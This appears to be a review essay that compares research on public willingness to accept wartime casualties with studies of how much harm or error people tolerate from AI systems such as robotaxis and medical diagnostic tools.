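Jentleson proposed in 1992 that Americans judge a use of force by its main aim, and that they are more willing to support restraining an aggressive state than changing another country's political system. Jentleson and Britton (1998), in *Still Pretty Prudent*, added humanitarian intervention as a third category and found that these aims best explained why support varied between missions. Eichenberg (2005), in *Victory Has Many Friends*, compared 22 episodes from the early 1980s to the Iraq War and concluded that the aim helps set the initial level of support and that success also affects support.

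These studies compared polls about different missions without random assignment, so other differences between the missions could explain the results. A mission to restrain an aggressor may also be shorter, cheaper or more popular with allies. The students in Hoffman's study, which gives a cleaner comparison, accepted more deaths to strike nuclear facilities in Iran than to prop up a government in Congo, as Jentleson would predict. In the Yemen experiment, however, they were most willing to replace the government for sheltering al-Qaida, less willing to do so for ethnic cleansing, and least willing when it threatened oil shipments. Hoffman and colleagues classed the oil mission as restraint, the type that is supposed to be most popular. People evidently judge the particular reason for a mission, and its broad category does not predict their judgment well.

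Justification also depends on whether the people a war is meant to help want it. In the Esor experiment, near-unanimous support among the Braam made respondents 19 percentage points more likely to choose a plan than almost no support did, the same effect as near-certain success. When respondents rated each plan on a five-point scale, consent had a larger effect than success. Consent still mattered when nobody was expected to die, so respondents were not treating it merely as a sign that the intervention would go smoothly. Dill and colleagues had expected consent to matter more when deaths were high or success was doubtful. Instead, it mattered less when deaths were very high, and the effect of near-unanimous consent grew as the odds of success rose from 50% to 80%, though the pattern weakened at 95%. This partly resembles the Iraq surveys, where believing the war was right did little to raise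 tolerance for casualties among people who expected it to fail.

### Appeals to those who have already died

Leaders sometimes argue, as George W. Bush did about Iraq, that a country must continue a war so that its soldiers will not have died in vain. Economists call such losses sunk costs because no later decision can recover them, and someone who considered only future consequences would ignore them. In *Don't Let Them Die in Vain*, Boettcher and Cobb (2009) tested the argument on a representative sample of more than 1,300 Americans after opinions about the war had hardened. They called it an investment frame because it presents soldiers' deaths as an investment that victory can redeem.

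The appeal raised tolerance among people who already thought the United States had been right to invade, but not among those who thought it should have stayed out. Appeals to past sacrifice seem to work only on people who accept the original reason for the sacrifice, and so to be a poor way to regain lost support. NC State (2009) reported that Cobb advised the Obama administration, which then faced mounting casualties in Afghanistan, to avoid Bush's information strategies.

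Other ways of presenting deaths affect support by changing how successful the war seems. In the spring of 2004 the American military began to contrast its few losses in particular operations with the many insurgents it had killed. *Echoes of Vietnam?* (Boettcher and Cobb, 2006) tested such comparisons in two experiments and found that people reacted less to American deaths when the ratio looked favourable. The political scientist Scott Gartner found that a short-term rise in deaths lowered support because people took it as evidence that the war was going badly. Some apparent sensitivity to casualties may therefore be a judgment about success, based on the death toll because people have no other evidence.

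### Soldiers and civilians

Unlike civilians, volunteer soldiers have agreed to some risk. Experiments differ sharply on how much civilian deaths affect public support for war.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) uses a vignette based on President Truman's choice in 1945. In the vignette, Iran attacks the United States, and the Americans expect to win the ground war that follows but lose 20,000 more soldiers. The president could instead end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians and others that it would kill 2 million. Sagan said in a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017) that about 60% of the first group and almost 60% of the second approved of the strike. The difference was not statistically significant.

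Some people would accept a strike that they would not have chosen themselves. According to Washington Monthly, almost half of those who read about 2 million deaths preferred the strike, while 59% said they would approve of it once the president had ordered it.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reran the scenario in 2024 with 2,957 American adults recruited online and varied the number of soldiers at risk. Support for the bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from 14% when no figure was given for American deaths to 50% when 40,000 were predicted. For the bomb that would kill 2 million, support rose from 15% to 36%. That 36% is well below the share who preferred this strike in the earlier study, even though twice as many soldiers were at risk, but the samples differed too much to show that opinion had changed. Support for the two bombs hardly differed until 8,000 soldiers were at risk.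 The researchers think respondents considered the ratio of foreign to American deaths. One respondent wrote, "I think that 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok."

A strike that reduced American losses from 8,000 to none won more support than one that reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both saved 8,000 soldiers. This fits Mueller's logarithmic relationship between casualties and support. Total support for a nuclear strike also rose from 28% to 40% when people who had seen only the larger bomb could choose the smaller one as well.

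Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats (44% versus 21%), but this gap almost disappeared among people with the same score on a scale of punitive attitudes. Party may still matter more than this suggests. The scale included questions about guns, abortion and the southern border, so a high score partly measures being a Republican.

The United States would win the war in every version, so expected success cannot explain any of these differences. American deaths changed people's choices, but those choices were between two ways of winning, so the vignette does not show that deaths would have turned people against the war.

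In Esor, foreign civilian deaths reduced support more than anything else, so the Iran results do not show that Americans are indifferent to them. The results probably differ because the Iran vignette involved a trade-off between civilian and American soldiers' lives, while the Esor plans mentioned no American deaths. *Attitudes Toward the Use of Force*, another experiment on 3,000 Americans, also found that people preferred attacks on military targets to attacks on civilians. The effect of civilian deaths on support also depends on who causes them. Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin (2024) found that reports of civilian harm in conflicts where the United States was not fighting, including Ukraine, increased support for American involvement.

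Consent partly explains how people weigh soldiers' deaths against those of foreign civilians. Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel on whether an army should endanger its own soldiers to spare foreign civilians. Respondents' answers depended in part on whether they believed the soldiers had consented to the risk. Similarly, some respondents in the 2024 Iran survey preferred the ground war because the troops had knowingly accepted the danger of combat.

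### Refusing to trade

*At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon, 2024) found that 79% of the Ukrainians surveyed, given a choice, rejected a Russian-controlled government whatever the costs. The other experiments in this section assume that people weigh deaths against results. In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, 1,160 Ukrainians chose between pairs of strategies for the next three months of the war. The strategies varied in civilian deaths, military deaths, the risk of a Russian nuclear strike, the territory Ukraine would give up and the likely political outcome, which ranged from full independence to a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv.

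In *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026) repeated their experiment with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. They also tested whether the deaths and risks in the original had been too low to affect people's choices. Half the sample saw the 2022 version. For the other half, they extended the period to a year and raised the highest figure for military deaths from 24,000 to 160,000 and the highest nuclear risk from 15% to 45%. Choices in the two halves did not differ significantly overall, and in both more than three-quarters still rejected a Russian-controlled government.

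Respondents were about 31 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it led to a Russian-controlled government, compared with 36 in 2022. Each of the costs lowered the chance of choosing a strategy by less than 6 points when the strategies in a pair offered different outcomes. When the outcomes were the same, respondents did try to reduce deaths, so they still cared about them. But better outcomes did not make them significantly more willing to accept deaths, which is evidence against the idea that tolerance rises with the value of what a war will achieve, at least among people defending their own country.

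Ethnic Russians in Ukraine and people more affected by the war were more willing to make concessions. Opposition to giving up territory also weakened. Ceding Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk reduced support for a strategy by 20 points in 2022 and by about 12 in the later survey. Over roughly the same years, the share of Ukrainians who believed their country would win fell from 97% to 88%. The success thesis would predict this pattern, but the researchers could not explain the change, and neither experiment varied the odds of victory. Each strategy came with a likely outcome, so respondents chose which outcomes they would accept, not how small a chance of victory was worth fighting for.

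It is also unclear whether respondents refused on principle. A person who expects a Russian-controlled government to imprison and kill its opponents could reject it to save lives, and would give the same answers as someone who thinks surrender is wrong whatever the consequences. Gray and Schein raised the same difficulty about people who say they oppose genetically modified food regardless of the risks. The experiment did show that even very large stated death tolls barely changed these respondents' answers.

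### Which factor moved support most

| Experiment | Largest effect | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues, acceptable deaths | A chance that diplomacy would work cut the odds of accepting more deaths by two-thirds | Striking Iranian nuclear sites rather than stabilising Congo more than doubled them |
| Hoffman and colleagues, Yemen | The reason for the mission | Expected success raised approval; expected deaths had no clear effect |
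| Gelpi, Iraq news story | Events that contradicted the reader's views | Surprising opinions had less effect |
| Dill and colleagues, Esor | 2,000 deaths among the people to be rescued: −24 points | Near-certain success and near-unanimous consent: +19 points each |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Iran | American deaths: support for the smaller bomb rose from 14% to 50% | Twenty times as many civilian deaths had little effect until 8,000 soldiers were at risk |
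| Dill and colleagues, Ukraine | A Russian-controlled government: −31 points | Deaths and nuclear risk: under 6 points each when outcomes differed |

The ranking in each row depends on the values the researchers chose. If the Esor plans had included a 10% chance of success, or had involved no more than 20 deaths, success might have ranked first. Dill, Myers and Schubiger warn against ranking the features by the size of their effects. Still, expected success did not dominate in the designs that compared it with a mission's purpose, peaceful alternatives or the wishes of the people affected.

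## Whether the reasoning carries over from soldiers to machines

Wartime polls and experiments suggest that expecting success makes people more willing to accept deaths, though other influences are sometimes stronger. Applying that finding to AI takes a further argument, which has four premises:

1. People weigh the harm a technology does against its benefits, as they weigh deaths against a war's aims.
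2. People accept more harm from a technology when they expect it to succeed.
3. Harm done by a machine is enough like a soldier's death for people to weigh it in much the same way.
4. People judge a technology's success by its overall results, so a good record can make up for an accident.

The wartime thesis holds for AI if all four are true, but the argument can fail at any of them. If people refuse to weigh the harm, no safety record will persuade them. If they judge each accident by itself, a good record will not protect a company from the public reaction to one terrible crash. Even a sound argument would apply only to public opinion, not to formal permission.

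### Weighing risk against benefit

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr used records of deaths and spending to estimate how much risk society accepts. He assumed that, through trial and error, society had already found an acceptable balance between accidental deaths and the benefits of technology. Starr concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as the power supply. The accepted risk also rose with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from a technology that was twice as useful.

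Starr compared a war with these risks. Assuming that society expected some lasting benefit from the war, Starr found that its risk to society as a whole was close to the average risk from disease. The article appeared while American soldiers were dying in Vietnam, and support for that war had been falling for years. The main weakness of Starr's method is that people may run a risk without accepting it.

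In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants rated the risk of each and others rated its benefit. Everyone then said whether the present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. In half of the judgments, participants said the activity should be safer, which counts against Starr's assumption.

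To estimate acceptable risk, the researchers divided an activity's perceived risk by how many times safer people wanted it to be. Acceptable risk tended to be higher for activities with greater perceived benefits, as expected if people weigh risks against benefits. But the correlation was fairly weak, at 0.42 among participants who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a repeat of the study, run online in 2013 with 75 Americans. They ranked the risks in nearly the same order as the 1978 participants, but the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Some of their answers are hard to make sense of. They rated handguns the riskiest item on the list and saw almost no need to make them safer, yet they wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer. The questionnaire took about an hour and a half,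 so fatigue may explain some of this.

Both studies compared different activities at a single time, while the argument about AI concerns one technology whose benefits seem to grow or shrink. The experiment on the fictional country of Esor tested that kind of change for war, and better odds of success increased support. In the study of 100 uses of AI, perceived risk and benefit helped explain attitudes, but that study also compared different uses.

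People's reactions to a risk depend on more than the number of deaths. Fischhoff and colleagues also had participants rate each activity on nine characteristics, such as how new the risk was and whether people took it on voluntarily. The ratings fell into two groups. Dread risks feel uncontrollable, may kill many people at once and provoke a gut reaction. Unknown risks are new, have delayed effects and are poorly understood by scientists or the people exposed to them. In the 2013 study, a lack of choice and control contributed more to dread than it had in 1978.

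On a seven-point scale for dread, the 2013 participants rated nuclear power 5.3, commercial aviation 4.5 and motor vehicles 2.6. They also thought people had much less control over the risk in a plane than in a car. Like an ordinary car, a robotaxi usually endangers a few people at a time, but its passengers cannot steer it, just as they cannot steer a plane. People will therefore probably dread robotaxis more than ordinary cars and less than nuclear reactors.

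In *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987), Slovic argued that the effect of an accident depends on what people think it signals about the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences if people see it as a warning of worse to come. Driverless cars are open to the same reaction because a company's cars all run much the same software, so an error that causes one crash may be present in the whole fleet, whereas a drunk driver's crash tells people little about other drivers. The company can correct the error in every car at once, but this will reassure people only if they believe it has done so.

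### A second reason for success to matter

The wartime thesis holds that people will accept deaths if they expect to win. Research on risk offers another explanation, that people who expect a technology to bring large benefits also think it less dangerous. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people tend to see little benefit in activities they consider risky, and little risk in activities they consider beneficial. The pattern depended on a person's overall opinion of the activity. Someone who likes the idea of driverless cars may therefore see a crash as a rare mishap, while someone who dislikes the idea sees the crash as typical. The first person tolerates the cars without feeling that they have accepted much harm.

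That finding is a correlation, so it is open to Berinsky's objection that both answers may simply express support. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment that dealt with part of this problem. In it, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read short passages that described either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and then rated everything again. A passage about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale and raised its benefit rating from 5.3 to 6.0, although the passage did not mention any benefits.

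The passages shifted the judgment they were meant to shift in only half of the cases. In those cases, the other judgment moved in the expected direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and confirmed the main result, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier.

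If this applies to AI, people who learn that a product is dangerous may come to think it less useful, though disappointment with a product will not necessarily make them think it more dangerous. Expected success would then sustain tolerance less reliably than the wartime thesis suggests, because an accident can weaken the expectation of success itself.

Researchers disagree about why judgments of risk and benefit are linked. Finucane and colleagues think people derive both from a general good or bad feeling. In a separate test on 54 Australian students, they found that the two judgments were more strongly opposed when people had only about five seconds for each answer, though the difference within individuals only approached statistical significance. Efendic and colleagues point out that the experiments do not show that feelings are the cause. People might instead reason that a government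 would not allow a dangerous technology unless it were useful, or that a widely used one must be fairly safe. Safety figures should influence people who reason this way more than people who rely on a feeling, which a single shocking photograph could change.

### How a crash differs from a death in battle

People may weigh deaths caused by a machine differently from deaths in war, partly because of who dies. Starr's ratio suggests that it matters a great deal whether the dead chose to take the risk. The American soldiers who died in Iraq had volunteered, and a robotaxi passenger has also chosen to take a risk, but a pedestrian has not, which should make people less tolerant of harm to pedestrians. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Philip Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the number of pedestrians killed. American drivers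 killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so total road deaths would fall to about 22,600 a year, just over half of the present 40,000. Koopman doubts that pedestrians would accept the change. However, volunteering may matter less than Starr thought, since Mueller saw support for wars fall in much the same way whether the dead were volunteers or draftees.

Companies also profit from robotaxis, whereas the hoped-for benefits of a war, such as national security, are supposed to reach everyone. Later studies by Slovic and colleagues linked dread to several characteristics, including an unequal division of risks and benefits, so private profit should lower tolerance. The effect would be smaller if the cars clearly protected pedestrians too, because the people who bear the risk would also benefit.

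In war, an enemy does most of the killing, and the public can direct its anger there, but a robotaxi company has no enemy to share the blame. A country at war also has a reason to keep fighting, because withdrawing its troops may hand the enemy a victory. Suspending a city's robotaxi service brings no comparable defeat. Both differences make people less tolerant of harm from machines. The industry could present dangerous human drivers as the enemy, but most of the people it would need to persuade are drivers themselves.

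A war is supposed to end, whereas a robotaxi service will go on causing some deaths for as long as it runs, with no final victory that could justify the earlier ones. Appeals to past sacrifice are therefore weaker for robotaxis than for wars. But a company can publish its accident rate every year, and a falling rate may sustain public tolerance better than the promise of an eventual victory.

It is also much easier to stop a robotaxi service than a war. The California DMV halted Cruise's driverless cars in a day, while an army that leaves overnight may endanger the people who relied on it. Being able to stop makes the public more willing to agree to a trial. After an accident, it also makes them more willing to end the trial, because a suspension seems to do little harm. If the cars were saving lives, the suspension leads to more deaths, but few people will notice them.

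The students in Hoffman's experiments accepted fewer deaths when diplomacy might work. Robotaxis always have an alternative, since people can drive themselves. If human drivers kill more people, the comparison should in principle make the public more tolerant of robotaxis, but the effect may be small in practice. *Risk within reason*, an article on how society manages risks to life, argues that people often give too much weight to the risks of frontier technologies and of acting rather than failing to act, and make too little effort to reduce voluntary risks such as those of driving. People therefore tend to neglect the deaths that result from leaving humans at the wheel. They may also compare robotaxis with buses and trains, which Koopman notes would still be safer per passenger-mile than a robotaxi that only matched a human driver. Human performance is less well documented for most other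 uses of AI than it is for driving, so those comparisons will be vaguer.

### A billion miles of driving

A hypothetical driverless fleet illustrates what the public would have to weigh. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, estimated that about 1.2 people died on American roads in 2024 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about 12 deaths over a billion miles, and a driverless fleet with 80% fewer deaths would be involved in about 2.4. The rate has been falling, so these figures may be slightly high.

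| Over a billion miles | Number of people | Can anyone name them? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with human drivers | 12 | Only if people had done the driving |
| Deaths with the fleet | 2.4 | Yes |
| Lives saved by the fleet | 9.6 | No |

The nine or ten people the fleet saved would never know it, nor would their families, but newspapers would print the names and photographs of the two or three who died.

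Machines make different mistakes from human drivers, so some of those two or three people might have lived if a person had been driving. If all 2.4 would have died anyway, the fleet has saved 9.6 people and killed nobody who would otherwise have survived. If none of them would have died, it has saved 12 people and killed 2.4 others. The death toll is the same in both cases, but a bereaved family could reasonably feel that the outcomes were very different.

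Chance would also affect the record, so two equally safe companies could have very different reputations. If deaths occurred independently at this rate, the fleet would have a 9% chance of killing nobody over the billion miles and a 10% chance of killing five or more. If Mueller's curve applied here, the first deaths would reduce public support the most, but he fitted it to wars with tens of thousands of casualties, so it is not a reliable guide to the effect of two or three deaths.

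Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants wanted motor vehicles to be about 5 to 8 times safer. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths would be five times safer, at the bottom of that range.

### Whether a good record can answer a death

The wartime thesis assumes that people look at the whole campaign and do not abandon it over one lost battle. Koopman doubts that the public will treat driverless cars the same way. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, he predicts that after each serious crash people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves, and that the company will get no credit for the crashes that did not happen.

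Koopman's main example is the collision that led to the suspension of Cruise. A human driver hit the pedestrian first and threw them into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over them. Koopman lists five things the robotaxi should have done better. For example, it had accelerated towards someone who was still in the crosswalk, but so had the human driver in the next lane. It could have stopped in time only by reacting faster than an alert person. After stopping, however, it set off again with the pedestrian trapped underneath. No reasonable driver would have done that, and Koopman thinks people find this hardest to forgive.

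The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, agrees that people judge the machines harshly, but thinks they are wrong to do so. Slotkin argues that people compare self-driving cars with an idealised version of themselves, and so delay a technology that would save lives. Slotkin's example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the road. The cars injured nobody, but they made the local news, and a member of the city's governing board called for a hearing. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers, and most of those deaths receive little attention.

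In the illustration above, each billion miles of delay leads to nine or ten more deaths. That figure is right only if the cars are that much safer, which is harder to show for deaths than for injuries because deaths are rare. Waymo had driven about 220 million miles by July 2026. Human drivers would be involved in only two or three deaths over that distance at the national rate. Koopman wrote that no company yet had enough data for a statistically credible conclusion about deaths.

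The figure also depends on robotaxis replacing cars that people would otherwise have driven. Koopman warns that cheap rides could draw passengers away from public transport and increase the total distance travelled. If robotaxis were 20% safer than human drivers, a 25% increase in distance would cancel the safety gain. If they were 80% safer, the distance would have to grow fivefold to do so. The warning is therefore much less serious for the fleet in the illustration than for a slightly safer car.

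Koopman also argues that the public might be right to reject a safer fleet. In another thought experiment, every American car becomes autonomous and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the dead are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. Koopman expects the public to focus on the 10,000 deaths rather than the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks that reaction would be justified.

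This example is an objection to relying on a single total, and counting deaths among children and pedestrians separately could answer it. Koopman proposes a set of minimum standards, all of which a fleet would have to meet. They include a record no worse than that of human drivers overall, no substantial extra risk for any identifiable group, and obedience to traffic laws. Slotkin's case is compatible with most of these standards, and the Waymo figures in the essay include separate ones for pedestrians and cyclists.

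The harder demand is that a robotaxi should never cause a death that a human driver would have avoided. No fleet can guarantee that, however safe it is on average, because it will make different mistakes from people. If the public insists on it, expected success will not protect a company after such a death. But Koopman concedes that attitudes might soften if companies proved their cars were 10 or 100 times safer than human drivers in terms of deaths. The fleet in the illustration is only five times safer, so it would not meet that standard.

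Koopman's prediction is plausible, but it rests on argument and a few cases rather than a survey. The San Francisco polls count against its strongest form, because support for driverless cars there rose after the Cruise collision, even though the car had done something no reasonable driver would do. However, the pedestrian survived, and the public might react differently to a death.

Koopman and Slotkin both doubt that better safety figures alone will win companies public acceptance. Koopman wants companies to stop relying on the claim that their technology is safer than human drivers, and to be open and accountable about the fact that it is still immature. Slotkin draws on medicine, which has learned over 30 years that patients can be safe without feeling safe, and that improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

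## How much machine error people say they will accept

Koopman thought people might accept driverless cars that were 10 or 100 times safer than human drivers. Researchers have looked for such figures by asking people how safe or accurate a machine must be. Their answers give an acceptance threshold, which is the error or accident rate, often relative to the human rate, below which people say they would accept the machine. This is the closest match in AI research to the wartime question of how many deaths a person would accept. If people stuck to their thresholds, a company could keep public tolerance by staying below them, and a single crash would matter only if it changed the overall rate.

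### Four to five times as safe

A widely quoted figure comes from the Chinese city of Tianjin, where Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people. One group judged a range of traffic risks for self-driving cars and another judged them for cars with human drivers. The questions gave each risk as deaths per kilometre driven or deaths relative to population. As CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018) describes, respondents chose between four answers: never accept, hard to accept, easy to accept and fully accept. For each kind of car, the researchers then fitted a curve of the form

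acceptance rate = a − b × log(risk)

As in Mueller's equation for war, each tenfold change in the number of deaths shifts opinion by the same amount. The researchers compared the risks at which self-driving and human-driven cars were equally acceptable, and found that the self-driving car had to be four to five times as safe, a 75 to 80% cut in risk. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* applies this to a worldwide toll of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000, which would have to fall to about three to five.

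The figure of four to five comes from comparing two groups, so no respondent had to name it. It measures how much more harshly people judged a risk when a machine was driving. Half of the respondents hoped for a far stricter standard, with self-driving cars 100 times safer than present traffic. The researchers called the lower standard "tolerable" and the higher one "broadly acceptable". One of them told an interviewer, in *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, that a single survey was "not conclusive" and that they hoped to repeat it in other countries.

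If The Argument's estimate is right, Waymo may already have met the lower standard for serious crashes, but many people in the magazine's poll wanted to ban the cars from their town. Meeting a standard can protect a company only if the public believes the company has met it.

### Thinking oneself a good driver

Most people believe they drive better than average, a form of overconfidence that psychologists call the better-than-average effect. This gives them a seemingly sensible reason to demand a very safe machine, because a car slightly safer than the average driver is still less safe than an excellent driver. Bonnefon explains in The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that if hardly anyone admits to being below average, hardly anyone will want a car that is only a little better than average.

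Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested this idea in three studies. In the first, 1,745 Americans imagined that the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft had begun to offer self-driving cars. They used a slider to show how much safer than the average human driver the car would have to be before they would ride in it, from 0% (the same accident rate) to 100% (no accidents). A randomly chosen half answered the same question about a human driver whose safety the company had measured. Everyone also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if all Americans drove as they did.

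The median answer to that last question was 66%. People who rated their own driving highly demanded more safety from the car, and how people rated their driving predicted this better than age or sex did. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Researchers at RAND had estimated that allowing the cars on the road at that level of safety, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. That estimate depends on people being willing to use them.

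The figure of 66% is less absurd than it looks, because most people are safer than average if a small minority of reckless drivers causes most crashes. The second study avoided this problem by asking 896 Americans where they ranked among the country's drivers, since only half can be in the top half. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. People were again less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human, except at the lowest safety levels. There, 19 respondents would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the very worst drivers, while only one person would ride with a human that unsafe. The researchers guessed that the 19 were technology enthusiasts.

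The wording of this second study was confusing. Respondents read a question about how much safer than the average human a car must be before people would buy one, with examples based on the lifetime odds of dying in a crash. They then had to answer with the number of drivers the car must outperform before they would ride in it. These are different quantities, so the exact figures are less reliable. The gap between human and machine is more reliable because the wording affected the answers about both in the same way.

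The third study tested whether information could reduce people's overconfidence. In May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, half of the 1,925 online participants first read about the better-than-average effect, with driving as one of the examples. Their average self-rating fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their threshold for self-driving cars did not change significantly. Across the whole study, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

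Overconfidence is probably not the main reason people demand so much of driverless cars, since telling people that they are ordinary drivers does not lower the threshold they set. In the first two studies, people who rated their own driving higher also set higher thresholds, but this may partly reflect how people use sliders, since someone who gives a high number on one question is likely to do so on the next. Shariff and colleagues cite research suggesting that people distrust algorithms more when they have less control over them, which fits the finding that lack of control adds to dread.

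People may care about how a harm comes about as well as how likely it is. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of itself causing harm. Participants preferred the first, although it left them with about twice the total risk. A driverless car that runs someone over resembles the second vaccine, because companies sell it as protection against crashes. Shariff and colleagues concluded that the industry may be wrong to promote the cars mainly on safety, since each death then looks like a broken promise.

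An experiment on trains suggests that particular mistakes also strongly affect how people judge AI. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system that looks for people in images. They gave it about 95 when it found everyone and only about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. Missing someone obvious lowered the rating further, but by much less. Koopman predicted that after a crash people would ask whether they could have avoided it themselves, but these participants lowered their ratings even for mistakes that a person might easily have made.

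### Doctors, patients and medical AI

Hospital staff can be stricter with AI than with human readers. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how a newly introduced algorithm for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis got its first patient wrong at a Copenhagen hospital, and how sceptical this made the team. At a morning conference in February 2022, they asked their department, from radiologists to secretaries, how often human readers may make mistakes and then "How often may AI models make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis?" The average answer was 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

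This was an informal poll of 44 people in one department, all of whom answered the question about humans first. The researchers also left out a forty-fifth person, who would have allowed humans an error rate of 30% and AI one of 80%. Including that person would have raised the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, and narrowed the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3. The staff wanted AI to be more accurate than their own profession is. The algorithm had made errors in 13% of cases in an earlier test, and human readers had disagreed with experts in 10 to 14%.

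A newer study of patients found almost no preference for having a human read eye scans. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, recruited readers of a British charity's newsletter about macular disease, which damages central vision. The 181 who finished the survey ranked 13 imaginary scan-reading services that differed in error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), speed, whether a human or an AI read the scan first, and whether a second reader checked the result. The error rate and the second check each accounted for about a third of the weight in people's rankings, while whether a human or an AI read first accounted for only 11%. Adding a second reader improved a service's average score more than cutting errors from 20% to 5%, and it made little difference whether that reader was human.

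The two results can both be right. Clinton and colleagues assumed that each feature adds to a service's appeal independently of the others, so they could not tell whether patients would accept a 10% error rate from a human but only 5% from an AI. More than half of the people who started the survey also did not finish it, and many of those who did had a university education.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 American adults for *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents imagined visiting a clinic where an AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph, and chose between pairs of visits. They were 19 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI matched a general practitioner than if it was worse than one. Matching a specialist raised the figure to 25 points, and beating a specialist to 33. The largest single gain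 came from matching a general practitioner, but people still preferred more accurate AI beyond that point. Having a clinician in the room added 18 points, and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11. Every visit on offer involved AI, so the experiment did not measure whether people would refuse it altogether.

Doctors set different standards for different jobs. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, asked 122 Australian dermatologists how accurate an AI must be to help a dermatologist make a diagnosis, and how accurate it must be to help other health workers screen for melanoma:

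| Lowest accuracy they would accept from the AI | Helping a dermatologist diagnose | Screening by non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best dermatologist | 22% | 15% |
| Equal to the best | 30% | 23% |
| Better than the average | 18% | 24% |
| Equal to the average | 19% | 25% |
| Equal to the worst | 4% | 7% |

About 7% did not answer. The dermatologists asked less of an AI that would help people with less training than themselves, which is reasonable because those people's diagnoses without it would be worse. In an earlier survey, from 2019, 63% had wanted the AI to match or beat the best dermatologist when supporting a diagnosis, compared with 52% here, or 56% of those who answered the question. The apparent fall could easily be chance, because both samples were small. Also, only 16% of those invited to the later survey took part.

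Patients seem more willing to accept accurate AI as an aid to doctors than as a replacement for them. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 52% of patients would accept an AI that outperformed radiologists, but only 15% would let an AI decide alone, even if it was highly certain. Nine in ten wanted a radiologist to look at the scan after the computer had.

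### Language models and agents

Most surveys about newer AI systems ask whether people approve of them, and few ask what failure rate people would accept. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12.4% on survey experiments, in which researchers could randomly vary a machine's error rate.

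*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) comes closest to giving a threshold of acceptable error for tools such as chatbots. Among 170 people who answered both questions, 24.1% required the highest level of accuracy from AI tools at work, but only 8.8% did in their personal lives. The shares requiring either of the two highest levels were 67% and 33%. People seem to ask for more accuracy when mistakes have worse consequences, which is consistent with weighing harm against benefit. But the researchers defined accuracy as how reliably an output matches what the user wants. They did not ask how often a tool may cause damage, or how it should compare with a person.

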